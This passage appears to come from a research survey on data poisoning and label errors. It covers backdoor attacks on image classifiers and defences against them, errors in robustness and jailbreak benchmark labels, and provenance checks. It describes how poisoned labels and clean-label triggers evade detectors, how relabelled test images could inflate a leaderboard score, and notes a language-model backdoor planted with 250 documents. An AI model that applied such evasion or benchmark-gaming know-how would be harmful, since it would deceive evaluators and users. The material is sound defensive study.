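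Most labelling mistakes also have no effect on a backdoor's attack success rate, because the formula already leaves out images labelled as the target class. The exception is an image that belongs to the target class but has another label. Even a model without a backdoor will assign that image to the target class, and this will count as a successful attack.

### When the attack changes the right answer

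Robustness tests can also introduce label errors that ordinary accuracy tests don't. A tester alters an image but keeps its label, assuming the change is too small to matter to a person. Usually the only safeguard is a limit on how far each pixel may change. If the altered image looks like something else to a person, a label that was correct for the original image is now wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) exploited this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They chose a defence with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, the model keeps giving the recorded label as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it as far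 as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then classified the altered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 automatic alterations and for 88% of the handmade ones. The defended model gave the original label on 96% of the automatic alterations, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof that the model's label won't change is valid, but it applies even when an alteration turns a 3 into a 5.

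Standard robust accuracy counts a model as correct when it keeps the original label, even if the alteration has changed the label people give, so it overstates the model's robustness. Training for robustness also made this error more common. When alterations within a limit of 0.3 had changed the human label, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did.

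The opposite error occurs when the model detects that the image has changed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier had misclassified.

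The team treated an image as still valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were no longer valid. In 39% of those, the attack had created such a clear picture of another class that most of the four made the same mistake as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

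On CIFAR-10, this distorts scores far more than mislabelling does. The 727 images are 7.3% of the test set, while audits put the mislabelled share at 0.5–0.8%. Correcting the dataset once can't fix the problem, because the attack alters the images differently for each model. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more than attacks on ordinary ones, so the most robust models may lose the most points.

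The corrected score is still a rough estimate. All three human raters belonged to the research team, and their accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on the originals. This implies they also misread between 11% and 15% of the originals, so the attack didn't cause all their mistakes. The team didn't check the 7,371 attacked images that the model got right. If some of those had also changed class, the score should give the model less credit for them, as in the MNIST experiment.

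*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also argues that tests should stop counting such images as successful attacks. It describes a simpler mistake too, in which an attack appeared to reduce one defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 to almost zero but changed the images by much more than the stated limit. When the changes stayed within the limit, the defence kept more than 20% robust accuracy in a preliminary test.

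### The state of the main leaderboard

Bartoldson and colleagues' model still ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust image classifiers. Its listed score is 73.71% instead of 79.49% because RobustBench still counts the invalid images as the model's errors. The runner-up, MeanSparse, is a modified version of the same model. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. The top two are 0.61 points apart, or 61 images, which is less than a tenth of the number of images whose labels Bartoldson's team rejected.

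The ranking has also stopped changing. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models across its four main tracks in July 2026, and none of the 98 in the largest track, CIFAR-10, dated from after 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a newer result of 76.63% on CIFAR-10, but its model has random elements and needs a different version of AutoAttack, so the score is not directly comparable with those in the ranking.

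### Labels in jailbreak and prompt-injection tests

Labels are harder to define in test sets for attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developers meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The label often records whether an attack worked, so someone has to judge the model's answer.

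Automated judges often disagree about whether a jailbreak attempt succeeded. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compared three of them and got a Fleiss kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) checked the accuracy and relevance of answers that four test sets label as successful jailbreaks, and a substantial share failed. The original labels aren't necessarily wrong, because some of the datasets count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a made-up poison recipe that is useless.

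Other errors are plain mistakes. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) first labelled text as an injection if it contained the attacker's exact words. The test software had changed the line breaks in longer messages, so every example of one attack was labelled "harmless". A detector that caught these attacks would have seemed to raise false alarms. The paper fixed the problem by running each task with and without the injection and comparing the results.

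*Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes an audit of several such test sets. For one of them, Open-Prompt-Injection, the researchers kept the official labels as the standard but added corrected ones, using a simple rule that counts an attack as successful if the model's response uses the answer words of the attacker's task. The audit also found a few jailbreak answers that dodged the request but were labelled "harmful".

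Careful work can produce much better labels. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents under attack, found 99.6% of the labels correct in a full reading of 1,200 records. In its first draft, fewer than one in ten of the labels on attacked steps had been correct, a problem discovered only by reading them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judge against 600 hand-labelled jailbreak attempts, though the labellers were not experts in the harmful subjects.

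### What a contaminated test set could hide

The same formula describes deliberate contamination, except that the attacker chooses both e and w. In Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment, the backdoored model had 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images and the clean model had 90.0%, so a buyer who compared them would prefer the clean one. If 1% of the test images were stop signs with the yellow square and the label "speed limit", the backdoored model would match about 90% of those labels and the clean model almost none. The backdoored model would then score higher, at 89.3% compared with 89.1%.

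Somebody could make a particular model look more robust without a backdoor by finding test images that the model gets wrong so firmly that an attack doesn't change its answer, then replacing their labels with that answer. Changing 100 labels out of 10,000 could raise the model's robust accuracy by up to one percentage point and lower a rival's by up to a point if the rival had been right on those images. That is more than the current gap at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking. Each changed label would look like an ordinary annotation mistake, and many would be on confusing images, where such mistakes are common.

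A perfectly clean test set prevents this kind of cheating, but clean accuracy still won't reveal a backdoor, and robust accuracy probably won't either. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 8/255 searches only images that look almost the same as the original. A backdoor trigger such as a yellow sticky note changes a few pixels by far more than that, so the search never includes it. A model can therefore score well on both measures, with correct labels, and still misread every stop sign that has a sticky note on it.

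### What the tests of backdoor defences leave out

Published scores for backdoor defences also depend on which datasets and attacks researchers choose. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on these defences from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% tested the defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 had the lowest error rates of the ten test sets in the 2021 audit, so accidental labelling errors probably did little to distort these papers' results. The greater risk is that the results don't hold for larger images. When the reviewers ran over 3,000 experiments of their own, every defence but one either left the backdoor working on ImageNet or ruined the model's accuracy on clean data.

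Many papers also leave out information a reader would need to notice such a failure. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences gave an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, gave clean accuracy. Most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor, which is what many users will have.

The attacks were often weak or old. Only about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get around it (about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). None of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021, and most used visible triggers. Clean-label attacks were rare, so many of the published success rates come from poison that a person could have caught by comparing each image with its label.

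## Ways to check that a dataset is clean

Comparing each image with its label finds only some kinds of bad example. A defender can also trace where the files came from, run statistical tests for unusual examples, or inspect a random sample to estimate how common bad examples could be. A contaminated dataset can pass any one of these checks because each tests a different property.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

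A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a photograph produces a different hash, and with modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for every image, users can reject any image that has changed since, which stops split-view poisoning through expired domains.

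Someone who can replace the images may also be able to replace the published hashes. A digital signature guards against this. The maintainer signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the list hasn't changed since.

In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand say they want the original data signed, and each revision signed by whoever made it. Every lasting change, even cropping a picture, becomes a new entry in a database that allows only additions. The team checks the database's certificate at each training run and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database. Such a record would expose a publisher that quietly changed its hashes, as volunteers accuse Stack Exchange of doing.

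The hash has to cover the label as well as the image. In Jha and colleagues' attack, the colluding workers change only labels, so every image would still match its hash. Signing each image together with its label and the annotator's name would show who chose the label, though not whether it is right. If somebody then finds three suspicious labels from the same annotator, the team can recheck everything that annotator did. NIST describes a related technique, poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to its source in the training set.

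These records only cover the period after they are made, so a photograph that was poisoned earlier can still have a valid hash, a valid signature and a complete history. In a real case mentioned by NIST, somebody submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files, which caused that ransomware to be misclassified. The hashes would have matched throughout, because the files were exactly what the attacker had uploaded. NIST therefore suggests protecting a dataset's provenance and integrity after cleaning it. A signature added before cleaning would also cover the poisoned examples.

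The joint guidance also tells buyers to consider asking suppliers to formally certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised, although a supplier that had never checked could truthfully do so. For data crawled from the web, which has no trusted curator, the agencies suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. That would make poisoning more expensive, but it would also exclude most ordinary photographs, and an operator with many sites of its own, like the Pravda network, could still meet the requirement. The agencies advise organisations that can't afford proper checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

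In May 2025, the agencies also suggested adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are only a few. That advice now looks weaker, because Souly and colleagues later found that 250 poisoned documents backdoored a language model regardless of how much clean text was in the training data.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some checks compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and biometrics. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the rules on data, as amended in July 2026. Developers must have suitable practices for documenting where data comes from, labelling it and cleaning it. Their training, validation and testing sets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The qualification matters because no check could show that a large dataset has no errors. If a high-risk system doesn't involve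 training a model, the rules cover only its test data.

A separate article covers cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists measures that developers must take "where appropriate", including some to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data. The list doesn't mention poisoned test sets, so protection for those would have to come from Article 10 or from the general duty to resist tampering. A reference set used to repair a model would presumably count as training data, but it is less clear whether one used only to calibrate a detector would. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or prescribes a method of checking.

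These rules don't apply yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

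### Inspection by people

Zeng and colleagues tested how well professional annotators find poisoned examples. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned the same 100 images in each set, using a different attack each time. One attack changed only labels, five changed only images, and ten changed both. The researchers recruited 48 annotators from three labelling companies and assigned three to each set, so each annotator saw only one set. The annotators looked at each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and the label fitted.

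They wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images on average. If that rate was the same for every kind of attack, the images they approved would have been contaminated as follows:

| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images missed | Poisoned share before inspection | Poisoned share of approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 8.33% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Image and label | 10.8% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Image only | over 86% | 10% | about 9.5% |

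In the first row, about 8 poisoned images and 818 clean ones pass inspection, so about 1.0% of the approved images are poisoned. Inspection removed roughly nine tenths of the poisoned images when the label was wrong, but the rest would still be enough to defeat some of the defences that the same team tested. I-BAU failed with 0.8% of its reference set poisoned, and MNTD failed with 1%. If only 1% of the images had been poisoned before inspection, the poisoned share of the approved images would fall to about 0.1%, which is much safer.

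The annotators did little better than chance at detecting image-only attacks. Somebody who flagged 10% of the images at random would miss 90% of the poisoned ones.

Having several people check each image helps only with poison that people can see. Suppose three annotators make independent mistakes and the majority decides. The miss rate for attacks on both image and label falls from 10.8% to about 3%, but for image-only attacks it rises from 86% to about 95%, because two people now have to notice something that each of them usually misses. Rejecting an image as soon as one annotator flags it lowers the miss rate for image-only attacks to 64%, but also throws out a quarter of the clean images. Even 64% is probably optimistic, because if a pattern is too faint for one person to see, the others will probably miss it too.

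The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and the researchers leave open how well people would do with larger images. One image in ten was poisoned, so the annotators had plenty to find. People who check thousands of images without finding anything may become less careful.

### Detectors that look for wrong labels

Confident learning, the method behind the best-known count of errors in test sets, looks for labels that a trained model confidently contradicts. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure:

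1. Divide the dataset into parts. Train a model on all but one part, let it predict the classes in the part left out, and repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.
2. For each class j, calculate a threshold tⱼ, which is the average probability that the model gives to class j for images labelled j.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of these as the likely true class. If it differs from the label, the label is suspect.

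Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for stop signs, 0.7 for speed-limit signs and 0.6 for warning signs. A photograph labelled "warning" gets a probability of 0.75 for "speed limit", which is above 0.7, so the method flags it. Another photograph labelled "warning" gets 0.85 for "stop". The method doesn't flag this one because the model usually gives stop signs an even higher probability, which is why their threshold is 0.9. A simpler method that compared each label with the most probable class would flag both.

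The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but the method treats every leopard picture as equally likely to be mislabelled. This is a simplification even for honest mistakes, since people presumably mislabel blurred pictures more often than clear ones, and it is plainly false when an attacker selects particular photographs.

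A flagged label may also reveal a problem with the list of classes. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet were labelled "projectile", a broader category that includes missiles. The errors the method finds aren't always the ones people see, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports such a mismatch on CIFAR-10.

A nearest-neighbour test needs no predicted probabilities. It uses a network's features to find the k images most similar to image i, and then calculates

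d(i) = (number of those k images with a different label from image i) ÷ k.

If k is 20 and 12 of the neighbours of an image labelled "deer" have other labels, its score is 0.6. A defender might delete every image with a score above 0.5, since most of its neighbours have different labels. A similar test averages the features of all the images with each label and flags an image that is closer to another class's average than to its own.

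All these methods rely on finding a conflict between an image and its label. Clean-label poison may cause no such conflict. For example, a speed-limit sign with a faint pattern still looks like a speed-limit sign and is labelled correctly.

### Detectors that look for a shared trace

Spectral signatures are meant to find images that carry the same trigger, whatever their labels. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, computes the features h of every image in a class, and finds the direction v₁ along which they vary most. In the version that *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives, an image's score is

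s = (h − h̄) · v₁,

where h̄ is the average of the class. As with SCR, the idea is that poisoned images shift the same way, which stretches the class in that direction. The defender deletes the images with the most extreme scores and retrains.

The original paper, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), reports that 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 could create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. After filtering, the error rate on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data. Others have since applied the method to models that process code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

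SPECTRE refines the spectral signatures method, which looks for a direction in which poisoned images differ from clean ones. Poisoned images distort the class average and the measured spread, which can hide that direction. SPECTRE estimates both with robust statistics, then looks for unusual variation that remains.

An attacker can avoid leaving a strong shared trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack and tests spectral signatures against it, using 100 poisoned images among about 800. The researchers specified the poisoned class and had the defence flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, although a random selection of 135 would have included about 17. The poisoned images' features hardly differed from those of the clean images, so the most extreme scores went to unusual but harmless images. NIST also reports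 that spectral signatures failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, and that such filters generally work best when a large share of the data is poisoned.

Checks for backdoors may also be limited in principle. NIST cites a result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. The yellow inspection stickers on speed-limit signs are an example of such a natural feature.

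A defender could use these scores to build a reference set by keeping the least suspicious images instead of deleting the most suspicious. Zeng and colleagues tested five automated methods this way, choosing 100 images from each class of a poisoned CIFAR-10. Under the *Narcissus* attack, 90% of images chosen at random from the target class would have been clean. The spectral method reached 94%, but a method that compared images with a typical example reconstructed from the model chose only poisoned images from that class. With flipped labels, the reconstruction method did better, choosing 93.3% clean images, while the spectral method's 82.7% was slightly below the 83.3% expected from random choice. A defender who doesn't know the attack therefore can't tell which of these methods to trust.

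### The October 2026 audit of flipped labels

A detector can also miss wrong labels if it uses features from a model trained on the suspect data. Training makes the model fit all the labels it is given, including the wrong ones. By the end of training, the features of a dog labelled "cat" may resemble those of real cats, so comparing the image with its nearest neighbours no longer reveals the error.

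*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measured how much this matters, using FLIP, the attack that creates a backdoor by changing only labels. The researchers ran the same nearest-neighbour test on the same poisoned labels and changed only the source of the features. When the attacker wanted dogs to come out as cats, the results were:

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
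| DINOv2, a public network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used for MNTD. Here it is the probability that a flipped label gets a higher suspicion score than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row isn't a usable defence, because a defender with correct labels would have nothing to check. But it shows that features from a labelled training set work very well for this job until the model has fitted the wrong labels, which rules out the explanation that the first row's result is due to such features being bad in general.

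DINOv2 computes its features without the labels under inspection, so an attacker who changes only those labels can't influence the features. Running it over all 50,000 images took about 8% as long as training the classifier once, whereas SPECTRE needs a complete training run before it can score any examples.

The researchers then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model, and the result of that retraining is what matters to a defender. Their best method compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for its class. The average excludes the most distant fifth of the class's images so that flipped labels distort it less.

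| Attack | Check used | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

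SPECTRE stops the first attack, as the FLIP paper reported, but only by deleting a fifth of every class. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in that attack, it had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the class-average method deleted 69. SPECTRE does much better if the user specifies which class the attacker chose, but no real defender would know this.

Filtering only partly stopped the second attack. Dogs and cats look alike, so the attacker can choose dogs whose neighbours are mostly cats. The researchers counted how many images of one class could take another class's label and still match the labels of at least half their neighbours. There were 265 such dogs for the label "cat" and no such trucks for the label "deer". For two other pairs of classes, the counts were 72 and 82, and about 24% of attacks still succeeded after filtering. The count therefore separated the easy case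 from the three hard ones but didn't predict how hard they were. The researchers tested only one pair with a count of zero, and a defender would need correct labels to compute the count.

DINOv2 features don't improve every detector. Activation clustering ignores labels and looks for a separate group of images within a class. On the dog-to-cat attack, it scored 0.903 with the poisoned model's features but only 0.122 with DINOv2's. The method depends on the structure that the backdoor creates inside the poisoned model, and DINOv2 has no backdoor. A defender checking for flipped labels and hidden triggers would therefore probably need both sets of features.

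The strong results also depend on familiar kinds of images. DINOv2 already classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from their nearest neighbours, but it might not place similar medical scans or satellite photographs near each other. The researchers tested only CIFAR-10, with one type of network and one trigger that worked reliably.

### When a better detection score gives a worse model

Researchers usually rank detectors by AUROC. In the dog-to-cat experiment, that ranking would have led a defender to the wrong choice. Each method below deleted the same number of images:

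| Method, all on DINOv2 features | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, simple count | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The method with the lowest AUROC gave by far the safest model. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but a defender deletes only the images at the top. At an AUROC of 0.967, a flipped label is outscored, on average, by 3.3% of the correctly labelled images. In this dataset that is about 1,600 images, more than the 1,500 flipped labels. Class averages did score clearly highest on the area under the precision-recall curve, which concentrates on the top of the ranking. But the trimmed version scored higher than a plain version that left slightly less of the attack intact (23.0%). Retraining is slower than calculating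 a score, but it is the only direct test of how safe the resulting model is.

The class-average method was also the first to fail when the attacker knew about it. The researchers gave the attacker the defender's code and restricted it to label flips that would look unsuspicious. When the attacker targeted the class-average method, that method caught 1.4% of the flipped labels, while the simple neighbour count caught 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour count is harder to evade because it is coarse. With the same limit on suspicion, the attacker found 579 usable flips under the class-average score but only 5 under the neighbour count.

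Switching filtering methods after the attacker had adapted didn't clearly help. With 5% of the data deleted, attacks succeeded between 14% and 24% of the time with either method, only four or five percentage points less than with no filtering. These figures imply that the adapted attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence, compared with about 95% for the original attack, so having to avoid detection reduced the attacker's success far more than the deletions did. A stronger attacker might avoid detection with a smaller loss of success, since this one could choose which labels to change but not what to change them to, and didn't redesign the rest of the attack.

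### What a random sample can rule out

A sampling audit doesn't try to find every bad example. It puts an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose a share p of a large dataset is bad, and an inspector checks n randomly chosen examples and recognises every bad one. The probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in n examples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the bad share is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. If the inspector finds one bad example, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

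Real inspectors miss things. If they overlook a share m of the bad examples, they recognise only p(1 − m) of what they check, and the number of checks becomes 3 ÷ [p(1 − m)]. With the miss rates from Zeng and colleagues' study, the requirements are:

| Rate to rule out | Inspector misses nothing | Misses 10.8% (image and label changed) | Misses 86% (image only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 340 | 2,100 |
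| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,400 | 21,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 34,000 | 210,000 |

Visible poison adds little to the number of images a person must inspect, but poison that changes only the image, and not its label, multiplies that number by seven. The total can then exceed four times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. If 5 of the 50,000 images in that set carried a faint pattern, one person could inspect every image and still have a 47% chance of missing all five.

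The last column understates the difficulty because the calculation assumes that every flagged image is bad, but the annotators also flagged 9.13% of clean images. At that rate, an audit of 21,000 images would produce about 1,900 false alarms and perhaps three real finds. Somebody would have to check each flagged image against better evidence, such as the original photograph. Without that evidence, the audit could not distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero.

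A class can also be badly poisoned even when the overall rate is low. If a class makes up 1% of the dataset, an audit of 3,000 random images includes only about 30 from it, enough to rule out a rate of 10% within that class but nothing lower. The experiments with GARD showed how much damage a few poisoned images can do when they all share a label. Auditors can look for poisoned classes by sampling each class separately, but they would need 300,000 checks to rule out a 1% rate in each of 1,000 classes.

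For a small reference set, checking a sample of the larger dataset first is usually a waste of effort. A random draw of 1,000 images is 95% likely to be free of poison only if at most about 0.005% of the larger dataset is poisoned, and showing that would take some 60,000 perfect checks. Drawing the 1,000 images and inspecting every one takes far less work. At the error rates in the study, this would remove about nine tenths of the images with deliberately wrong labels, along with about 90 good ones, but most correctly labelled poison would remain.

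## Whether a defender can manage without trusted data

Professional annotators miss most correctly labelled poison, so even a hand-checked reference set may contain some. A defender might therefore prefer a method that needs no reference set. Several exist, and some score very well in tests, but there is a general argument that none can work on every dataset.

### Why a defender has to assume something

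The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Poisoned examples can look just like natural ones.
2. A method that sees only the mixed dataset has to treat identical datasets alike, whatever their history.
3. So no such method can be right about every dataset, and each must assume something about the data or the attack.

In the yellow inspection sticker example, an honest photographer and an attacker could deliver identical photographs. Flagging them raises a false alarm if the photographer was honest, while keeping them misses the attack if there was one.

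Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, support the premise about natural features with examples rather than a theorem. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. In another example, pasting a small tennis ball onto a photograph made an ImageNet model trained on unaltered data predict "tennis ball". The researchers also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made models more likely to classify them as deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

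These examples vary in strength. A photograph with a tennis ball pasted into it does contain a tennis ball, so the model's answer is arguably right. The hats are more convincing, although Khaddaj and colleagues call the edited images only "at least somewhat" realistic. The argument's premise is that poison can look natural, but much published poison doesn't. For example, a stop sign labelled "speed limit" contradicts thousands of correctly labelled stop signs. The argument therefore rules out a method that stops every attack, but not one that stops most known attacks.

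The premise about identical datasets is true by logic, but it applies only to the files themselves. A defender who also knows where the files came from has more information.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. It requires an assumption, which need not take the form of verified examples.

### What a clean majority is worth

An obvious assumption is that most of the data is good. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) works out how much a defender can learn when a share α of the data comes from the distribution of interest and an adversary may choose the rest.

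Suppose a dataset has 500 measurements close to 0 and 500 close to 10. If half of the measurements are fake, nothing in the data shows which half. A method can still narrow the true average down to two candidates, 0 and 10. One verified measurement of 0.3 would then identify 0 as the right one.

The researchers proved more general results for averages in many dimensions, given enough data and a known limit σ on how widely the good data spreads in any direction:

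- If α is at least 0.51, an algorithm can give a single estimate whose error is at most a constant times σ.
- If α is smaller, it can give a list of candidates whose length is at most a constant times 1/α. At least one candidate is within a constant times σ√(log(2/α) ÷ α) of the true average.
- Choosing among m candidates should take roughly log m verified examples. For some problems, a single one is enough.

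Even when most of the data is clean, the result depends on σ, the limit on the standard deviation of the genuine data. Suppose 600 measurements are close to 0 and 400 are close to 10. If the 400 are fake, the true average is about 0. But all 1,000 might be genuine measurements of something that takes two values, in which case the average is about 4. A defender who knows only that most of the data is genuine cannot rule out either possibility. Knowing that σ is 1 rules out the second, because the standard deviation would then be about 5.

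These results don't carry over well to image classifiers. Charikar and colleagues describe their own bound for a simple linear classifier as "essentially vacuous", since a model that ignores its input and guesses would satisfy it. Their most general guarantee concerns average loss on good data, which is also low for a backdoored model. The proofs rely on the idea that bad data either resembles good data and does little harm, or stands out enough for an algorithm to remove it. Clean-label backdoors don't fit this idea, because a handful of altered images can closely resemble good data and still do a lot of harm.

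### What the usual defences take for granted

Khaddaj and colleagues sorted existing defences by what they assume, often without saying so:

| Assumption | Example | What violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images form separate groups inside the network | Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering | Poison designed to blend in with clean images there |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the image | Neural Cleanse | A larger trigger that looks natural, such as a hat |
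| Training on poisoned images doesn't help the model with clean ones | Inverse self-paced learning | Some clean-label poison, which also teaches the model correct labels |
| The features a model needs each appear in more images than the attacker can alter | Ensembles with a mathematical guarantee | Ordinary datasets, in which many useful features are rare |

They then proposed an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a given feature when the training set contains k such images. The strength of the feature is

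s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more such image changes the model. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first. This sidesteps the problem of the identical photographs, because the defender no longer needs to know who put the feature there.

Measuring strength takes a lot of computation. The team trained 100,000 models for each experiment, mostly on random halves of CIFAR-10, to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another's labels, deleted the top-scoring 10% of the dataset (20% in one test) and retrained. In eight tests, accuracy on images with the trigger started between 11% and 76% and rose to between 83% and 85%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6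 to 3.3 percentage points. Because the method always deletes a fixed share, it would also remove 10% of a dataset that contained no poison.

In one of the eight tests, the assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and even half of those were enough to install the backdoor fully. Adding one more poisoned image therefore made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. But the researchers noticed the failure by comparing their scores with the true list of poisoned images. A defender without that list would have had no sign that the assumption was wrong.

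### Meta-Sift and the search for a small clean set

After showing how much contaminated reference sets harm defences, Zeng and colleagues proposed Meta-Sift, which tries to extract a clean reference set from the poisoned data itself. It relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean images does badly on poisoned ones. For example, a model that has seen only ordinary road signs will give a low probability to the label "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square.

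The method therefore looks for the split that makes the two parts disagree most. If D is the whole dataset and B the part to keep, the task is to

choose B to maximise Σ L(θ_B, z) over the examples z outside B,

where θ_B is the model that minimises Σ L(θ, z) over the examples z inside B.

The inner problem trains a model on a subset B of the data, and the outer problem looks for the B whose model has the highest loss L on the remaining data. This alone doesn't identify which part is clean, because a model trained only on the poison would also do badly on clean images. Zeng and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that at least half of the data is clean and requiring B to be at least that large.

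Nobody could try every possible split of 50,000 images, so the algorithm approximates the search:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. In a second pass, let a small network give each image a weight between 0 and 1, based on its loss. Train the classifier mainly on the images with high weights, and adjust the small network so that the images with low weights are the ones the classifier gets most wrong.
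3. Repeat the process with different random seeds to get five pairs of classifier and weighting network. Each pair scores a copy of the dataset in which every image has been randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred.
4. Average the five weights for each image, and keep the same number of top-scoring images from every class.

This is close to MW-Net, but with the rest of the suspect data in place of the trusted images. The algorithm imposes the requirement that B contain at least half the data only indirectly, by starting all the weights high and stopping before many of them have fallen.

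Meta-Sift chose 1,000 images under each of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and none of them was poisoned. It also chose no poisoned images under nine attacks on each of three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Existing defences worked about as well with the selected images as with truly clean ones. I-BAU, for instance, left attack success at 5–11% with Meta-Sift's selection, compared with 5–19% with a clean set chosen at random. Selection took roughly eight minutes on CIFAR-10.

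Larger selections were less reliable. In a dataset of German road signs, selections of up to about 4,000 images stayed almost free of poison when the attacker had flipped labels, but under the *Narcissus* attack this held only up to about 2,000. Those 2,000 images are 5% of the dataset, which is plenty for a reference set but too little for training a good model.

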